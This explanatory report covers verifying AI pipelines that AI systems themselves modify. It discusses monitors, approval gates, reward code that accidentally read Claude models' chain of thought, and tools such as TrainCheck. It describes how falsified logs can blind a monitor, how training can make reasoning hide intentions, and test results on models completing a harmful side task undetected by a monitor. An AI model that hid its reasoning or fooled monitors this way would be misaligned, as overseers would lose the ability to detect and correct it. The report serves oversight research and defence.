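# Verifying safety properties when AI systems modify their own training and inference code

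## What AI systems now change in their own pipelines, and what can be checked

An AI model's pipeline is the code that gathers its training data, trains it, translates it to run on particular chips and serves it to users. AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, so a model can change the program that trains its successor or the program meant to monitor it.

Computer scientists have worked for decades on programs that check other programs and on programs that rewrite themselves. This work is a starting point for determining what can be verified, and with how much certainty, when an AI system changes its own training or inference code. But the methods require an exact statement of what must not happen, and few such statements exist for trained models.

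### The layers a model can reach

The pipeline begins with the data a model learns from, which consists of text, tasks and model answers. Training code computes weight updates, which are small adjustments to the billions of numbers (weights) that determine a model's behaviour. It includes data-handling programs and reward code, which scores a model's attempts at a task and so determines what the model learns to do more often. A mistake in reward code can train the wrong behaviour without stopping the run. At Anthropic, for example, reward code once read the model's written reasoning, which it was not supposed to read.

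Inference code runs the trained model and returns its outputs. Training and inference code both rely on compilers, which translate human-readable code into machine instructions, and on kernels, short programs that each carry out one numerical operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The harness is the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. Some research agents already rewrite their own harness and keep the versions that do better on tests.

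An AI system normally changes the weights only indirectly, by editing the data or the training code that produces them. This is a good reason to check the change while it is still code, because a person can read an altered line of reward code, but nobody can tell from the billions of trained weights what that line did to them. The trained model is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from trained weights rather than written code, and most methods for checking programs do not carry over to it.

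Agents that keep changing after release can be described in much the same way. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write the agent at step *t* as A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t), where Θ is the model's parameters, M is memory, T is tools and skills, and W is the workflow that connects them. The last three belong mostly to the harness. They worry most about reuse, because a note that was harmless when the agent stored it can become an instruction, then a standing rule, then permission to use a tool, without any single step looking like an attack.

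### What the laboratories report

The most detailed account of current practice is *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. If anything, it is an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and the remainder includes automatically generated files that no human wrote.

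Estimates of the share of code written by AI depend heavily on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive. In October 2025 it estimated that the figure held for a minority of teams and that the company-wide share of merged lines was nearer 50%.

Newer figures are higher. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90%, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The prospectus also puts the average daily volume of code per engineer, over the three months to the end of September, at more than 45 times the 2024 average. In the June account, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The two multiples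 may not be comparable, because the June figure describes a typical engineer's merged lines and the prospectus gives an average over contributed code. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

These percentages do not separate the layers, so a line on a billing page counts as much as a line of reward code. Anthropic's examples show Claude working on both training and serving. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the interface to Anthropic's models by a factor of a thousand. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one debugging flag in about two hours.

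Anthropic also gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic points out that the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was. For verification, the correctness checks matter more than the speed, because a rewrite with an error they don't cover would still pass.

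An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, which is a useful but modest share. People noticed these bugs because a public service misbehaved, so the sample probably contains few silent errors, which give wrong results without a crash or warning and are the most worrying kind in a training run. Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the result does not measure how well Claude reviews code written by Claude, where author and reviewer may miss the same errors. Anthropic also does not give a false alarm rate.

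Human reviewers cannot easily make up the difference, because human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes how the company tracks the work it delegates and the monitoring of its agents. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude itself studied how the company carries out some 15,000 sampled tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings behind these figures.

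The same figures cover two monitoring systems. One checks agents' actions before they run, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. The other checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. A person sees only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so most of the oversight comes from whatever software selects those 50.

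Outsiders can confirm only part of this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial exception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed the company's staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance explained much of the gain (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers outside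 the company have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

### An agent inside the training run

Merged code usually changes a pipeline between training runs, but an agent can also intervene during a run. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), a developer's account of its own work, describes an agent that reads a network's internal state during training and works out what the network is failing to learn. The agent then changes the data, the objective (the quantity that training optimizes), the update rule or the architecture. For many of these changes, the agent writes small programs, which the company calls code layers, and inserts them into the network. Ordinary training adjusts everything else, including how much the network relies on each program.

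One experiment used CLRS-Text, a set of problems built from classical algorithms. A conventionally trained network solved problems of the sizes it had seen but failed at the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Code layers added during training raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, served as the agent modifying itself. It raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions from 64% to 71% with a code layer that reads its internal states.

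Code layers are awkward to verify. Each is a written program, so a person or a proof tool could examine it alone. But its inputs are numbers from the learned component, and training determines how much influence the program has, so a proof about the program would not establish how the whole network behaves. Accuracy scores do not establish this either. doubleAI also cites work from 2026 in which coding agents edit weights directly, so those changes cannot be inspected as code.

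### Specifications, proofs and monitors

Before anyone can verify a change, someone has to write a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. "The new training code should be safe" is too vague to verify, but "The training code never opens the files that hold the test questions" can be used once someone has listed the files and defined "opens".

That second rule is a safety property, meaning a requirement that some bad event never happens. Any run that breaks such a rule does so within a finite opening stretch, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation, so a finite record is enough to show it. The term covers rules that may have little to do with safety in the everyday sense, such as a rule that a file never exceeds a certain size. It doesn't cover "the model is honest" until someone restates that in terms of events that a record could contain.

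Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every run the proof covers, including runs that never take place. The drawback is that somebody must describe the program and its surroundings mathematically, and the proof holds only as far as that description is accurate.

Runtime verification requires less but gives weaker guarantees. It checks an actual run against a specification, either during the run or from its log. Engineers add instrumentation, small pieces of code that send out an event whenever something relevant happens. A program called the monitor processes these events one at a time, updates a small internal state, and reports violations. For many specifications, a tool can generate the monitor automatically.

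After each event the monitor gives one of three verdicts. Let *u* be the sequence of events so far:

- "satisfied" if every possible continuation of *u* meets the specification;
- "violated" if no possible continuation does;
- "not yet known" if some continuations meet it and others do not.

While the run can continue, a monitor checking the rule about test questions can never return "satisfied", because the next event might be the forbidden one. It can only return "violated" or keep waiting. For the requirement "at some point a person inspects the run", the monitor can permanently return "satisfied" after an inspection, but it can't return "violated" while the run can continue, because an inspection may still happen.

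A monitor can never reach a verdict on some requirements. Suppose a training service must keep saving backups forever. The monitor will always return "not yet known", because backups could still stop after any number of saves or resume after any gap. Adding a deadline fixes this. "No more than 1,000 updates pass without a backup" is a safety property, and a monitor can check it by counting updates.

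Adding a deadline does not help check a requirement that compares several runs. For example, the requirement that new code train the same model whether or not anyone is watching compares a watched run with an unwatched one, so it cannot be checked from a record of either run alone. This matters for AI systems because many of the things people most want to know about a model concern what it would have done in other circumstances.

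A gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect, whereas a monitor may report a violation only after the harm. A gate can consist of a proof, a set of tests, a human signature or an automated review like Anthropic's. Chen and colleagues distinguish a score for how useful a candidate change seems from the evidence of safety and authorisation that the system requires before adopting it. A gate can easily conflate the two, but a higher test score is evidence that a change is useful and does not authorise it. Even a change that meets the safety condition has complied only with the controls built into that condition at that step, which may leave out things that users need.

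Each of these methods has a trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the method does not check. A fault in any of these parts could void the guarantee without the method detecting it. For a proof, the trusted base usually includes the program that checks the proof and the chip that runs the code. For a monitor, it includes the instrumentation and the log.

### One rule, six events

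One example is the rule "no weight update runs on code that was not approved first". It uses three kinds of event: in edit(*v*), a person or an AI agent produces version *v* of the training code; in approve(*v*), a reviewer approves it; and in update(*v*), the system runs a weight update with it. The system tells versions apart by computing a fingerprint from the full contents of the code. The fingerprint is a short string that in practice changes whenever the code does.

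The rule requires that, for every version *v*, if event *i* is update(*v*), then some earlier event *j* < *i* is approve(*v*). To check this, the monitor only needs to store the set *S* of approved versions, which starts empty. Each approve(*v*) event adds *v* to *S*. An update(*v*) event changes nothing if *v* is in *S*, and otherwise produces a permanent verdict of "violated".

| No. | Event | Approved set *S* afterwards | Verdict |
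|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve(A) | {A} | not yet known |
| 2 | update(A) | {A} | not yet known |
| 3 | edit(B) | {A} | not yet known |
| 4 | update(B) | {A} | violated |
| 5 | approve(B) | {A, B} | violated |
| 6 | update(B) | {A, B} | violated |

The monitor detects the fault at event 4, where version B changes the weights before anyone has approved it. The approval comes at event 5, so an auditor who checked only at the end whether every version in use had an approval would have passed this log. Without event 4, the verdict would have stayed at "not yet known" until the run was over and no more updates could follow. Only then could the monitor have returned "satisfied".

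The weights have already changed by the time the monitor reports the violation. The operators can go back to a copy saved after event 2, if they kept one. Or they can check before each update and reject any version that isn't in the same set *S*, which prevents event 4.

All of this assumes that the log is accurate. Suppose the training code writes its own log, and version B records its first update as update(A). The monitor then receives approve(A), update(A), edit(B), update(A), approve(B), update(B). The monitor works correctly but finds no violation, because the log is false. The false entry could be unintentional, since version B might keep reporting a fingerprint that the program stored at start-up and never refreshed.

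The usual remedy is to have a separate launcher, which the training code cannot modify, keep the log. The launcher computes the fingerprint from the files it is about to run and writes the event to storage that the training code cannot alter. It must also prevent the program from loading more code after it starts, or an approved version could load an unapproved one. This is an improvement, but it still depends on trusting the launcher, and the same problem returns if an AI agent writes the launcher's next version.

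Any method of checking raises two questions: what is guaranteed, and what must be trusted? In the example, the guarantee is that any update run on unapproved code is detected at the event where it happens, provided the log is complete and true. The trusted base is the launcher, the fingerprint function, the storage and the monitor itself. The guarantee does not cover the reviewer's judgement, since the rule requires only that an approval exists. It also does not cover the data, because approved code can learn from a file that nobody has looked at. The answers differ considerably between a flight controller, a compiler and an agent that rewrites itself.

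## Anthropic's reward code that read the model's reasoning

Before answering a hard question, a current language model usually writes a long chain of thought, in which it plans, tries approaches and corrects itself. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, for signs that the model intends something it shouldn't. During 2026 Anthropic disclosed several times that its reward code had been reading the chain of thought too, which the company had meant to prevent. The fault caused no crashes. Although the rule the code broke is easy to state exactly, Anthropic trained at least three models with the fault before disclosing it.

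### Why a developer would hide the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, called episodes, and learns to repeat what the reward code scores highly.

Suppose the task is to write a program that passes some tests, and the model writes in its reasoning that it will copy the expected outputs into the program instead of solving the problem. If the reward code reads that sentence and lowers the score, the model can recover the lost points either by no longer copying or by no longer writing about it. Training favours whichever is easier, and leaving out a sentence is often easier than solving the problem. The developer could then end up with a model that still cheats but no longer mentions it in its reasoning.

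Penalising bad intentions wherever they appear, including in the model's reasoning, trains the reasoning to look good. Reasoning that looks good is then much weaker evidence about the model.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview published in April, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is a complete account of how the model reasons. The company relies on a weaker claim, that a model needs the written text to carry out long chains of dependent steps, so it probably can't do sophisticated step-by-step planning on a topic that never appears there. Training that rewards or penalizes the text could undermine even this claim if the model learned to disguise what it writes.

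### The incidents in order

The earliest case concerns Claude Opus 4, from 2025. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* for this case and attributes it to unclear priorities. Anthropic had apparently not decided whether to keep the reasoning out of training. There was no clear rule for the code to violate, so this was more a missing specification than a bug.

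In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model's testing, to clarify that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought.

The next disclosure came two months later, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A technical error had let the reward signal take the model's reasoning into account on fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, which occurred disproportionately late in training, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The share is tiny, but a developer would particularly want to see the model's reasoning on such requests.

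On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger fault. During the training of Mythos Preview, reward code had been able to see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes came from three areas:

- tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface;
- office-related tasks;
- a small set of environments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. (An environment is a task setting together with the code that scores it.)

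The same fault had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two separate errors had therefore affected Opus 4.6, and the figure in its system card covered only the smaller one.

The fault was already present while Anthropic was training Opus 4.6. The company presumably did not know of it in February, or the system card would have given a much higher figure. The fault therefore went unnoticed from at least some point in that training until after the model's release. It also remained after the smaller error was discovered, though that discovery would have been a natural time to look for similar errors. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic should have reworked its development process then.

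After the April disclosure, a reader commenting on Redwood Research's post pointed out that the fault had also affected Claude Opus 4.7, in 7.8% of episodes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports accidental exposure in roughly 0.1% of episodes and again attributes it to technical errors.

Another commenter asked whether Claude had written the faulty change, and nobody in the thread answered. Redwood Research suggests, in what it labels wild speculation, that the mistake happened because many groups build environments in parallel, any of them can make it, and nobody is responsible for ensuring that none does. That could happen with human or AI programmers. The problem would probably get worse as AI systems write more of the environments, because Redwood Research expects current models to work hardest at whatever their training might check and to miss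 problems like this one.

### A rule about two runs

Computer security has a name for the broken rule, noninterference: changing a hidden input must not change the output. Let *x* be everything the reward code may look at, meaning the task, the model's actions and its final answer. Let *c* be the chain of thought and *R* the reward. The rule is

R(x, c) = R(x, c′) for every *x* and every pair of reasoning texts *c* and *c′*.

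The same *x* must appear on both sides because reasoning is supposed to affect the reward indirectly, since better reasoning leads to better answers. The rule forbids only a direct effect, where identical answers earn different scores because different reasoning came before them.

Suppose reward code P for the programming task gives 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Code Q does the same, except that it gives 0 whenever the reasoning contains the phrase "copy the expected outputs". Only P satisfies noninterference, because Q's reward also depends on the reasoning.

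| Episode | Tests | Phrase in the reasoning | Reward from P | Reward from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | no | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | failed | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | failed | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | passed | yes | 1 | 0 |

A monitor that receives only the first three kinds of episode cannot tell P from Q, however many it receives. Episode 4 distinguishes them, but only for someone who already knows that passing the tests should earn 1. Many rewards are scores such as 0.62 from a trained model, and no formula gives the correct score for comparison. A single recorded score could come from a grader that ignored the reasoning or from one that lowered the score heavily because of it. Scoring the same answer again with different reasoning and comparing the two scores can show whether the reasoning affected the reward.

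Noninterference is therefore not a safety property, because showing a violation requires two records with the same *x* but different reasoning and different rewards.

A stricter rule, which a monitor can check one run at a time, is that the reward code never receives the reasoning text. A single logged input containing reasoning shows a violation. Code that follows this rule also satisfies noninterference, provided no copy of the reasoning gets in by another route. Code that receives the full transcript and ignores the reasoning satisfies noninterference and does no harm, but it breaks the stricter rule.

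Anthropic's 8% figure is the share of episodes in which reward code could see the model's reasoning. It measures violations of the stricter rule, but not how often the reasoning changed the reward.

### What the proposed checks would catch

Redwood Research proposed two checks. The simpler one, which tests the stricter rule, is to take 100 random episodes and see whether the exact input to the reward code or reward model contained the reasoning.

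If a fault affects a share *p* of episodes, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the Mythos Preview fault, that chance is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%, so the inspection would almost certainly have found it. For a fault in 0.01% of episodes, the chance of missing it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

| Share of episodes exposed | Model | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
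|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 0.02% | 36 |
| 0.1% | Opus 4.8 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper limit) | Opus 4.6, smaller error | 99% | about 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the samples come from the whole of training and that the inspector recognises the problem on sight. Redwood Research adds that somebody must have told the inspector that the reasoning should not be sent to the grader. Sending a full transcript would seem normal to a person who was only checking whether the scores looked sensible. Before the first big training run, a laboratory may also have no representative sample of its environments.

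Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare faults. These errors arise in particular environments, so they tend to affect many episodes from one environment and none from others. Inspecting a few episodes from every environment would find any fault that affects most episodes in one of them, however small that environment's share of training. The smaller Opus 4.6 error involved a single type of request, so sampling by task type would have been much more likely to catch it than 100 random draws from the whole run. Redwood Research similarly suggests concentrating some of the auditing on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

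The second check tests noninterference directly. It takes a random episode, changes only the reasoning, reruns the reward code and checks whether the score changes. A program can do this at scale without a human reader. Some graders give slightly different scores to identical inputs, so the program must first measure that variation and then look for larger differences.

In this check, a single changed score that noise can't explain disproves the rule, because the rule is supposed to hold for every pair. Unchanged scores can only support the rule, however many there are, and how strongly they support it depends on the replacement text. Code Q reacts only to one phrase, so swapping one innocuous piece of reasoning for another would never expose it. Replacement texts in which the model says it will cheat would be more revealing, since a grader would be most likely to punish those.

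Proof is possible for part of the problem. If a small program removes the reasoning before any reward code runs, and the reward code has no other access to it, noninterference follows from that structure and nobody has to analyse the graders. The components that must be trusted are then the removal program and whatever marks the boundaries of the reasoning. Those boundaries are less reliable than they sound because, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview occasionally writes text that resembles its private reasoning in the part of the response meant for the user. Reward code is supposed to read that part, so even a perfect filter would let this text through.

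A commenter in the thread said software development had already solved this problem, with a test that fails if reasoning reaches the reward and runs automatically before anything goes into serious use. Anthropic already had a gate of this kind for environments, which it screened before training for reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task) and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. During training, monitors checked episodes for bad behaviour by the model. As Anthropic describes them, neither check looked for reasoning in the reward code's input, and the monitors examined the model's behaviour, not the scoring code, where the fault was.

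Redwood Research estimates that noticing the fault in the 4.6 models would have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch such environments fairly reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' guesses about a codebase they hadn't seen. Even if they are too low by a factor of ten, this is little work for a company that trains models on this scale.

### Whether the exposure changed the models

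Anthropic considers it plausible that the reward code's access to Mythos Preview's reasoning affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, but is uncertain how much.

One commenter under Redwood Research's post argued that the reasoning should not have affected the scores, because in office tasks and computer use a grader only needs to judge whether the model completed the task. On this view, the code would have satisfied noninterference despite receiving the text. Others replied that a grader often works from a general description of good conduct, and would mark down a model that announced it was about to cheat. Anthropic's own account supports the reply. In some cases, the code that saw the reasoning included preference models, which are trained to score how good a response is, and Anthropic accepts that this would have applied some supervision to the reasoning. Nobody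 has published the size of the effect on the scores, although the second check could measure it if Anthropic kept the episodes and graders.

The models' later behaviour gives mixed evidence. The SHADE-Arena test gives a model a long ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tells it to complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic later reported in the Opus 4.8 system card that Mythos Preview, at maximum reasoning effort, mentioned the side task in its reasoning in only about 21% of attempts. One would expect this from a model that had learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning.

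But Opus 4.7, with almost the same exposure, mentioned the side task in about 77% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which had the same fault, did so in about 99%. Exposure alone can't explain this pattern. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than the other models, which may explain more of the difference. The measurement is also unstable. In February, Anthropic used a different version of the test and got 26% for Opus 4.6.

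After finding the errors in Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic ran further tests to see whether the reasoning had become harder to monitor. In one test, the model had to follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, while answering difficult exam questions. A model that can do this has more control over what a monitor sees. This control peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and then declined, and Opus 4.8 had one of the lowest scores. The peak is consistent with exposure having made reasoning harder to monitor, but the Opus 4.7 result fits that explanation poorly, because control had already begun to fall in that model despite its 7.8% exposure. Another test counted how often the model wrote out a known solution path for mathematics and physics problems that have a limited number of them. Opus 4.8 did about as well as other recent Claude models.

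An older experiment tested for a different problem, a hidden code in the reasoning. Anthropic trained two copies of the Opus 4.6 base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and one with a paraphrase that would have destroyed most hidden signals. The two copies performed about equally well on a mathematics competition. This is good evidence against a hidden code that helps with mathematics, but it does not show whether the model left intentions out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase would leave them out too.

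The direct way to settle the question would be to train the same model twice, once with the fault and once without, and compare the results, but each training run at this scale is extremely expensive.

Other parts of training may also shape the reasoning. Anthropic starts each model's training partly on reasoning written by earlier models, and some models in that line had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models could inherit a habit of leaving things out even if no later reward code read their reasoning. In Redwood Research's post, one author guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He puts more weight on the models' habit of thinking in the visible answer, which graders are meant to read, than on the accidental exposures.

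### How much the failure mattered

Redwood Research mainly criticizes Anthropic's process, because Anthropic repeatedly failed to notice that its training code did not do what the company said it intended. The same kind of mistake that exposed the chain of thought to training can also expose other things a developer means to keep out, such as safety tests. A model accidentally trained on those tests could pass them without being any safer.

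In the same post, Redwood Research concedes that Anthropic's case for its models' safety relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood does not take the incidents as representative of how carefully Anthropic does its safety work, and expects the company to take more care with the parts its safety case depends on. This seems fair, although Anthropic does make some use of readable reasoning. Its monitor for staff use of Claude reads the chain of thought, and its moderate confidence in its monitoring rests partly on tests of how well models can hide a side task in that reasoning.

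Anthropic's own judgement is close to its critics'. It wrote that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes posed no significant safety risk for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but that the standard of rigour they reflected would not be enough for more capable models.

Redwood Research praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. It bases this on the fact that OpenAI's models often openly state an intention to misbehave, and it has heard of people at the company working to protect this separation. Neither piece of evidence comes from inspecting the reward inputs, and the public learned of the Anthropic faults only because Anthropic reported them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as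 those it disclosed, but had not expected Anthropic to choose to reveal them all.

According to the brokerage Webull, Anthropic also estimated in that August report that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The figure for Opus 4.8 was 0.1%, so whatever the company had fixed by May did not protect every later training run. Anthropic has since introduced controls meant to bring the share below 0.1%. Meeting that target would not guarantee noninterference, which allows no exceptions.

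## TrainCheck and Plumbline: checking training runs for silent errors

In 2022, a project that began at the AI company Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion weights. Training took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI. For ten days, copies of parts of the model on different GPUs drifted apart, and no one noticed. Nothing crashed, and the loss, a measure of prediction error that developers watch during training, looked normal.

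BLOOM was too big for one GPU, so the software split most layers across several GPUs. It left some very small layers whole and gave a copy to every GPU in a group. These copies should have stayed identical, but they drifted apart. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, traced the drift to the optimizer, the component that updates the model's weights using gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The optimizer shrinks gradients that are too large, but a bug made it do this to the copied layers only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates. The BLOOM team recalls in Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* that it got this optimizer only at the last moment and had to fix various bugs in it before training began, but it describes the training itself as surprisingly smooth.

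The drift would have become obvious once someone merged the pieces into a single model. Developers found it earlier while investigating another error, and needed at least nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. Michigan Engineering (2025) reports a worse outcome, in which the final models were unusable and months of computing were wasted. The paper's account is more credible because an engineer who worked on BLOOM supplied details. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 updates and by 4.7% after 4,000.

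BLOOM's fault was not unusual. The same paper examines 88 silent errors with known causes. About a third were in users' own code, and another third were in training frameworks, the shared libraries users' code runs on. Most of the rest were in mathematical routines, hardware and compilers.

### How TrainCheck learns its rules

The loss is a poor way to detect silent errors because it summarizes millions of operations and fluctuates even in a normal run. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a monitor that checks simpler conditions closer to the code, such as whether two copies of a layer are equal. These conditions are safety properties in the sense used earlier, and each one either holds or doesn't, so the monitor needs no statistics.

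TrainCheck infers these rules from runs that developers believe to be correct, such as a framework's official examples. Writing them by hand would take too long because frameworks change constantly.

TrainCheck first instruments an example program. It wraps the framework's functions to record each call's inputs and outputs, and wraps the model and the optimizer to record each change to them. Logging all the weights would be far too slow, so TrainCheck stores only a fingerprint of each table of numbers. It also records the context, such as the training step and the GPU's role.

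TrainCheck then searches these records for facts that fit one of its templates. Five of them are:

- two variables have equal values, even as the values change;
- one event always happens during another (an optimizer step always changes some weights);
- certain calls always happen in a certain order (the program clears old gradients before it computes new ones);
- an argument is always the same, or always different, from call to call;
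- a call's output always has some attribute, such as a particular number format.

Most of these candidate rules hold only in some circumstances, so for each one TrainCheck sorts the cases in the record by whether the rule holds or fails, then looks for conditions that separate the two groups. The table below shows a simplified version for the candidate "two sets of weights are equal".

| Pair of weights | Equal? | Whole layers, not slices? | On different GPUs? | In GPU memory? |
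|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one small layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two slices of one large layer | no | no | yes | yes |
| Two different small layers on one GPU | no | yes | no | yes |

All three conditions hold for the equal pair. The last one also holds for both unequal pairs, so it doesn't distinguish them from the equal pair, and TrainCheck drops it. The other two together exclude every unequal pair. The rule becomes "weights are equal if they belong to whole layers on different GPUs". The real check compares weights only for the same layer at the same step. If TrainCheck finds no conditions that separate equal pairs from unequal ones, it discards the candidate.

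A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this one. In the example run, failing cases outnumbered passing ones 38 to 1 because so few weights belong to copied layers.

Finally, TrainCheck instruments a new run, this time recording only what the chosen rules need, and reports any violation together with the relevant records.

TrainCheck inferred the rule about weights that catches the BLOOM error from a run on only two GPUs, which used a different optimizer from the faulty run. That rule still applied to the faulty run, but the rules TrainCheck had inferred about the first optimizer's function calls did not, because the second optimizer split the work into different calls. In the reproduced run, the bug first took effect at the second step and TrainCheck reported it at the third.

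### What TrainCheck caught and missed

The main test used 20 real silent errors, which Jiang and colleagues reproduced on small machines. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, all within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that watched curves such as loss and accuracy together found two, both where the model had stopped learning altogether. A tool that checks the shapes of arrays found one. TrainCheck's report identified the exact cause for 10 of the 18 errors and came close for the other eight.

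In one of the two errors TrainCheck missed, the program miscounted its steps and stopped early. In the other, it saved a corrupted copy of the model. TrainCheck does not track ordinary program variables, so it had no record of either error.

The detection rate of 18 out of 20 is probably optimistic for an arbitrary new fault. Six of the 20 errors came from the study that had guided the choice of templates, and the rules came from official examples matched to each framework. When Jiang and colleagues instead drew five example programs at random, the detection rate for the 18 errors averaged 76%. The misses often involved specialised features that few of the examples used.

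TrainCheck also helped find six bugs that nobody had diagnosed, three of which developers have since fixed. Users had already reported that something was wrong in these cases, so the result is good evidence that TrainCheck speeds up diagnosis, but weaker evidence that it would notice a problem nobody suspected.

On 63 tutorial programs without known bugs, the false alarm rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck learned from five or six examples, and below 5% when it learned from two or three. Even a low rate can produce many alarms, because six examples yield about 3,000 rules. Jiang and colleagues cut these to about 100 for practical use. In one of the six new cases, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the bug. Many of the others were reported because the program did not call a function that the example model used but the user's model did not need.

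Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%. The worst case was a toy model that took 1.6 times as long, because its steps were so short that logging added a lot to each one.

### Comparing a run with a reference

TrainCheck needs only examples of normal behaviour, not a known correct answer. Another approach is to compute the correct answer independently and compare the training run's results with it. We call the independent source of that answer a reference.

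Two correct programs rarely produce identical numbers, because computers round after each operation and so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Splitting a model across GPUs changes the order of millions of such sums. A comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and developers often just pick a few per cent.

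*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures the tolerance instead. It runs a trusted single-GPU version of the program twice, the second time with inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much the model amplifies harmless rounding at each point. TTrace then gives the single-GPU and multi-GPU programs the same weights and data, runs one iteration of each, and flags any intermediate result that differs by more than rounding would explain.

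The paper supports this with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the expected relative rounding error in a model's output grows roughly in proportion to L × ε, where L is the number of layers and ε is the relative rounding error of one operation. One assumption is that layers do not greatly magnify small changes, which the paper shows is likely for newly initialised transformers, the usual design of language models. In experiments, two bugs caused errors of around 100ε, while ordinary rounding errors stayed near ε, so the two were easy to tell apart.

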